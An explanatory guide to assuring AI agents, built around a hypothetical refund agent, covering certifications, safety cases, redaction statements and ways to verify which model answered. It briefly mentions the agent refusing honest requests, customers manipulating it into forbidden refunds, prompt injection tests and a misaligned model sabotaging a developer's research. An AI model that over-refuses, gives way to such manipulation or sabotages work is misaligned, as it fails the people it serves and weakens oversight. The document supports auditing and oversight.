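A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run something. To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Larch would have to show, for example, that it assesses the risks of its AI, gives someone responsibility for them and corrects problems. Larch could do all this and still have an agent that gives way 14 times in 1,000 conversations. The certificate would be a reason to expect Larch to deal with those failures properly.

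SOC 2 is an American accountants' examination of how a service company protects its customers' data and systems. Security is always part of it, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. Suppose Larch has a rule that a departing employee's password must stop working within a day. For a type I report, the accountant checks whether the rule existed and could work on 1 March. For a type II report, the accountant might take the records of 12 people who left during the year and find one whose password still worked three weeks later. The report would list that exception, so a buyer should read it rather than just ask whether Larch "has SOC 2".

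DuploCloud, a software company, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 type II report together. Trend Hunter's *DuploCloud Completes Its SOC 2 Type II Examination* correctly explains that, for the SOC 2 report, accountants examined how controls for security and related criteria worked over a period, while the certificate concerned responsible management of AI. A customer could not learn from either one how often an AI product gives wrong answers.

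#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closer to that question because assessors test the agent itself. Schellman, which Desai runs, lists six subjects that the standard covers: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, and Schellman collects the audit evidence. Certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for accountants, now holds AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certifications and a SOC 2 type II report.

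A large number of tests can sound more conclusive than it is. KPMG (2026) announced that its product aIQ Capture had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered risks including invented answers, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. If 150 of the tests were prompt injections and the agent resisted them all, it could still fail against 2% of such attacks. A buyer should ask how many tests of each kind AIUC ran and how many the product failed.

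In 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, began to offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination. Desai, whose firm stands to benefit, calls this promising. The combination makes sense because an agent might pay the wrong person even if its password rules are good, or behave well in tests and then have its instructions rewritten by a former employee. But Larch releases a new version every 14 days, so quarterly tests would still miss most of its versions.

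#### System cards and safety cases

The section on outside tests in a system card is the developer's summary, and readers should compare it with the assessor's own report. Sometimes the system card is clearer. When a reader of METR's GPT-5 evaluation asked which version METR had tested, METR's Lucas Sato answered that it was "gpt-5-thinking" and that OpenAI's system card was clearer on this point. More often, the developer has a reason to make the result sound broader than it was. For example, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 linked METR's findings to a threshold that METR had not set out to check.

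A safety case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about safety. Larch might claim that forbidden refunds will cost a shop with up to 2,000 attempts a month less than £2,000 a month, and support the claim like this:

1. No refund can exceed £100. Tarn requested £101, and the payment software refused.
2. The agent gives way in at most 6.3 of 1,000 attempts. Tarn's test supports this at 95% confidence.
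3. The shop gets no more than 2,000 attempts a month. Its message logs show this.
4. The expected loss is therefore at most 2,000 × 0.0063 × £100, or £1,260.

Writing out the argument shows where it could fail. If someone publishes a trick that always works, the second step no longer holds and the total is invalid. Larch would then depend on its rule that refunds stop after ten forbidden payments in a week, which would keep the loss near £1,000 if someone noticed those payments at once. Larch should add that rule to the safety case, with evidence that staff do notice such payments at once.

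Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 is much longer but has a similar structure. It lists the claims that must stay true for the argument to also cover the company's next models. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model on a large scale. If one did and had weaker safeguards than Anthropic, a misaligned model would have a better chance of sabotaging that developer's research.

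### A one-page statement, and a misleading one

Larch's buyers will not read a whole safety case, but they will probably read one page. The table compares an accurate statement about version 4.0 with the kind of text found in sales brochures.

| Item | Accurate statement | Misleading version | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Customers who press the agent in English for a refund that the shop's rules forbid rarely get one | "Our agent is secure" | Nobody can test it, because "secure" could mean anything from refunds to stolen addresses |
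| Version | Agent 4.0, running on the model version of 5 April 2027 | "The Larch agent" | A buyer can't tell whether Tarn tested the version on sale |
| Criterion | At most 5 forbidden refunds in 1,000 test conversations, agreed in April before the test | "Exceeds industry benchmarks" | It names no benchmark and no limit |
| Assessor and ties | Tarn, chosen by the association of online shops. Larch paid £10,000 for the test and pays Tarn £60,000 a year for computer security | "Independent experts" | It hides Tarn's name and a contract worth six times the fee |
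| Access | Tarn used the finished agent and read all transcripts and the refund log, but could not examine the underlying model | "Full access" | Larch itself has no access to the inside of the model |
| Dates | First test finished on 7 June 2027, second on 22 June | "Tested in 2027" | The agent may have changed many times since |
| Results | First test: 14 forbidden refunds in 1,000 conversations, above the limit. After a repair: 2 in 1,000 new ones. The long-run rate could be up to 6.3 in 1,000 (95% confidence) | "99.8% safe" | It leaves out the failed test and the uncertainty, and turns one kind of failure into a score for safety |
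| Exclusions | Vouchers, other languages, protection of customers' data | None given | Buyers will assume that Tarn tested everything |
| Open findings | The agent refused 4 of 200 honest requests. Larch plans a repair by 12 July | "No known issues" | It is false |
| Withheld | The wording of messages that fooled the agent. The counts include them | None given | Readers don't know that anything is missing |
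| Validity conditions | Valid until the next version on 12 July, or earlier if the model, instructions or tools change or someone publishes a trick that works | A badge without a date | An old result looks like a current one |
| Decision | Larch's product manager released the agent on 28 June, with refunds capped at £50 until 12 July | "Approved by Tarn" | Tarn reported the results and approved nothing |

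"99.8% safe" is probably the most dangerous entry because its arithmetic is correct. The agent held firm in 998 of 1,000 conversations. An advertising regulator could easily prove that "no known issues" is false, but would find it harder to challenge a correct number with the wrong label.

The agent met the criterion of five in the test, but the accurate statement also gives the upper limit for its long-run failure rate, 6.3, which Larch would rather not print. To bring that limit below five, Tarn would have needed about 1,260 conversations with only two failures. A shop that needs the stronger result can ask Larch to pay for a larger test.

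Tarn should sign the parts of the page about its work. If Larch later edits them, the association can compare the edited page with Tarn's copy.

### What a redaction statement tells a reader

Tarn's reason for withholding the successful messages is easy to accept, because other people could copy them. Readers of frontier assessments have to rely much more on what the assessor tells them about missing material. METR's wording changed a good deal over 2026:

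| METR's work | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage argument for Claude Opus 4.6 | Redacted information "did not have a large influence" on the conclusions | Five passages missing from Anthropic's public report |
| May: argument about automated research, updated review | Anthropic's report "relies substantially on non-public evidence" | Evidence that Anthropic used but did not publish |
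| May: AI agents inside four developers | "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions", except where noted | Material missing from METR's report |
| 20 October: misalignment argument | "No redactions were made to our review" | METR's review |
| 5 November: speed of AI research at Anthropic | Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" | METR's report |

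The March review is the most useful model because METR assessed the redactions as well as announcing them. It considered what kind of material was removed, whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether the balance between the company's interests and the public's was reasonable, and whether any of METR's substantive disagreements depended on the redacted passages. Anthropic had given "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four of the five redactions. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without helping the public much, but that Anthropic could have published part of one with little harm to itself.

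An assessor can also describe the kinds of material left out. For the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato listed details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. According to Sato, these omissions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list appeared in an online discussion, but it should have been in the report.

Even listing redactions can be hard. In November, METR found that it could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It described the important gaps in a table and in the text.

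Readers can easily misunderstand "no redactions". When Jurkovic and colleagues used the phrase in October, they were referring to their own review. They had worked from Anthropic's internal risk report, but the public had a redacted version, which could still be missing a great deal.

A developer can also leave evidence out of a report from the start, so there is nothing to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes such a case. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on specific redactions, but Anthropic's argument drew on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. It had made the same exception in March for what Anthropic told it in private correspondence.

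Readers also can't learn from a redaction statement what the developer never showed the assessor. Whether missing material is "important" is the assessor's opinion. METR made that judgement in its study of four developers, for example, and a reader with different concerns might have judged differently. A good statement should therefore explain whether the developer could remove material or stop publication, whether it did, what kind of material is missing, why it was removed, whether the conclusion depends on it, and whether the assessor agrees with the removal. It should cover the developer's report and the assessor's separately.

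### Proving that the system in use is the one tested

Even an honest statement about version 4.0 is no use to a shop that is running version 4.1 without knowing it. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026), Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, complains that the same name may refer to a different model tomorrow than it does today. Tang proposes three steps for developers.

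The first is to publish a hash of every model they put into use. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing anything in the file changes the hash. Tarn could print the hash of Larch's instructions in its report without revealing the instructions. If Larch's engineers later deployed the wrong file, comparing the hashes would expose the mistake. A dishonest company, however, could keep reporting the old hash while running something else.

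Customers can replay a conversation to check whether the operator is still running the model they tested. A model can normally give different answers to the same question, because it picks its words partly at random and the computers add small variations of their own. If the operator removes both sources of variation, the same model must give the same answer every time. Tarn could keep 50 questions and answers from its test and ask the questions again in August. It would have to keep them secret, or the operator could send just those 50 to the old model.

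Tang's second step is to run the tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify which program ran there, and to keep complete, unalterable transcripts. The third is to deposit an exact copy of the model with someone else and publish it at a point set in advance, such as when public models surpass it in every dangerous ability the developer tracks. Anyone could then repeat the tests, but this would expose a false report only long after the model's initial release, and the deposit would create another copy that could be stolen.

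#### A cryptographic proof for each answer

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) takes a more direct approach. Users today cannot check that an answer came from the model the provider names. A service that passes on requests might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the text. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an assessor similarly does not know whether the model it tested is the one the public gets.

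FlashProve, which Anthropic's researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, works roughly like this:

1. The provider calculates a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the model's weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. The customer downloads the commitment, a file of 6.5 MB.
3. With an answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed model produced it. The proof reveals nothing about the weights.
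4. The customer's computer checks the proof, which takes about 17 to 21 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens. Such a proof is almost 19 MB.

If Tarn prints the commitment in its report, a customer can confirm that today's answer came from the model that Tarn tested.

The main obstacle is cost. The team tried the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, and producing proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as simply running the model, or 94 times under the heaviest load. No provider will pay that for every answer. But proving one answer in 1,000 would add only about 7%, and customers could pick which ones after receiving them. If a provider secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, 60 such spot checks would catch it with a probability of

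1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The software is also unfinished. The team proved the protocol's main properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so people still have to check that by hand.

Hashes can be used today, at least for files such as Larch's instructions and for models whose weights anyone can download. Replays work wherever the operator supports them. FlashProve is a prototype, and buyers should not expect suppliers to offer it in 2026. Even when it matures, it will prove only which model answered, so Larch could pass this check with new instructions, a faulty payment system and no £100 cap.

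### Do certificates create false confidence?

Critics of certificates worry that people will believe more than the assessor established. Desai, who sells assessments, concedes that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Confusion can arise even without a certificate, and METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* because people were unsure whether it was an auditor. In the headline of its announcement, KPMG is the first Big Four firm with an AIUC-1 certified AI capability, and a hurried reader could think that AIUC had certified the firm's AI in general instead of one product.

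False confidence does harm when a certificate replaces a better check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents on the market have a serious flaw. Certification stops 60% of the flawed agents and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. A careful buyer's own trial would find 70% of the flawed ones and reject no sound ones. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for many others:

| What the buyer relies on | Flawed agents among those that pass |
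|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| The certificate alone | 4.5% |
| The buyer's own trial alone | 3.2% |
| Both, if they err independently | 1.4% |

The certificate more than halves the risk for a buyer who had no means of running a trial. But a buyer who drops a trial because the agent is certified ends up worse off than before, even though the certificate is accurate and the assessor honest. The critics are right about buyers who do this. Most small shops have no means of running a trial, though, so abolishing certificates would hurt them most.

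A certificate's value also depends on how strict the certifier is. AIUC, unusually, tests agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and also offers insurance for AI agents. A company that earns money from certificates has a reason to issue many of them, unless it also has to pay when a certified agent fails, which gives it a reason to refuse agents that are likely to fail. Buyers should therefore ask whether AIUC insures the agent they are considering, and how much of a loss it would bear itself.

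Certifiers can reduce the confusion by displaying the details prominently. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets companies in its public registry add a mark for AIUC-1 to their entry, and says this makes it easier to judge how trustworthy their agents are. The mark will help in this way if the entry lists the product, the version, the date of the last test and the exclusions. A mark beside only the company's name would encourage the mistake that Desai describes.

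Larch's customers can protect themselves with little effort. A shop owner who buys the agent with an AIUC-1 certificate should keep reading the refund log every week. The owner should also try a few voucher tricks on the agent before switching vouchers on, because Tarn never tested them.
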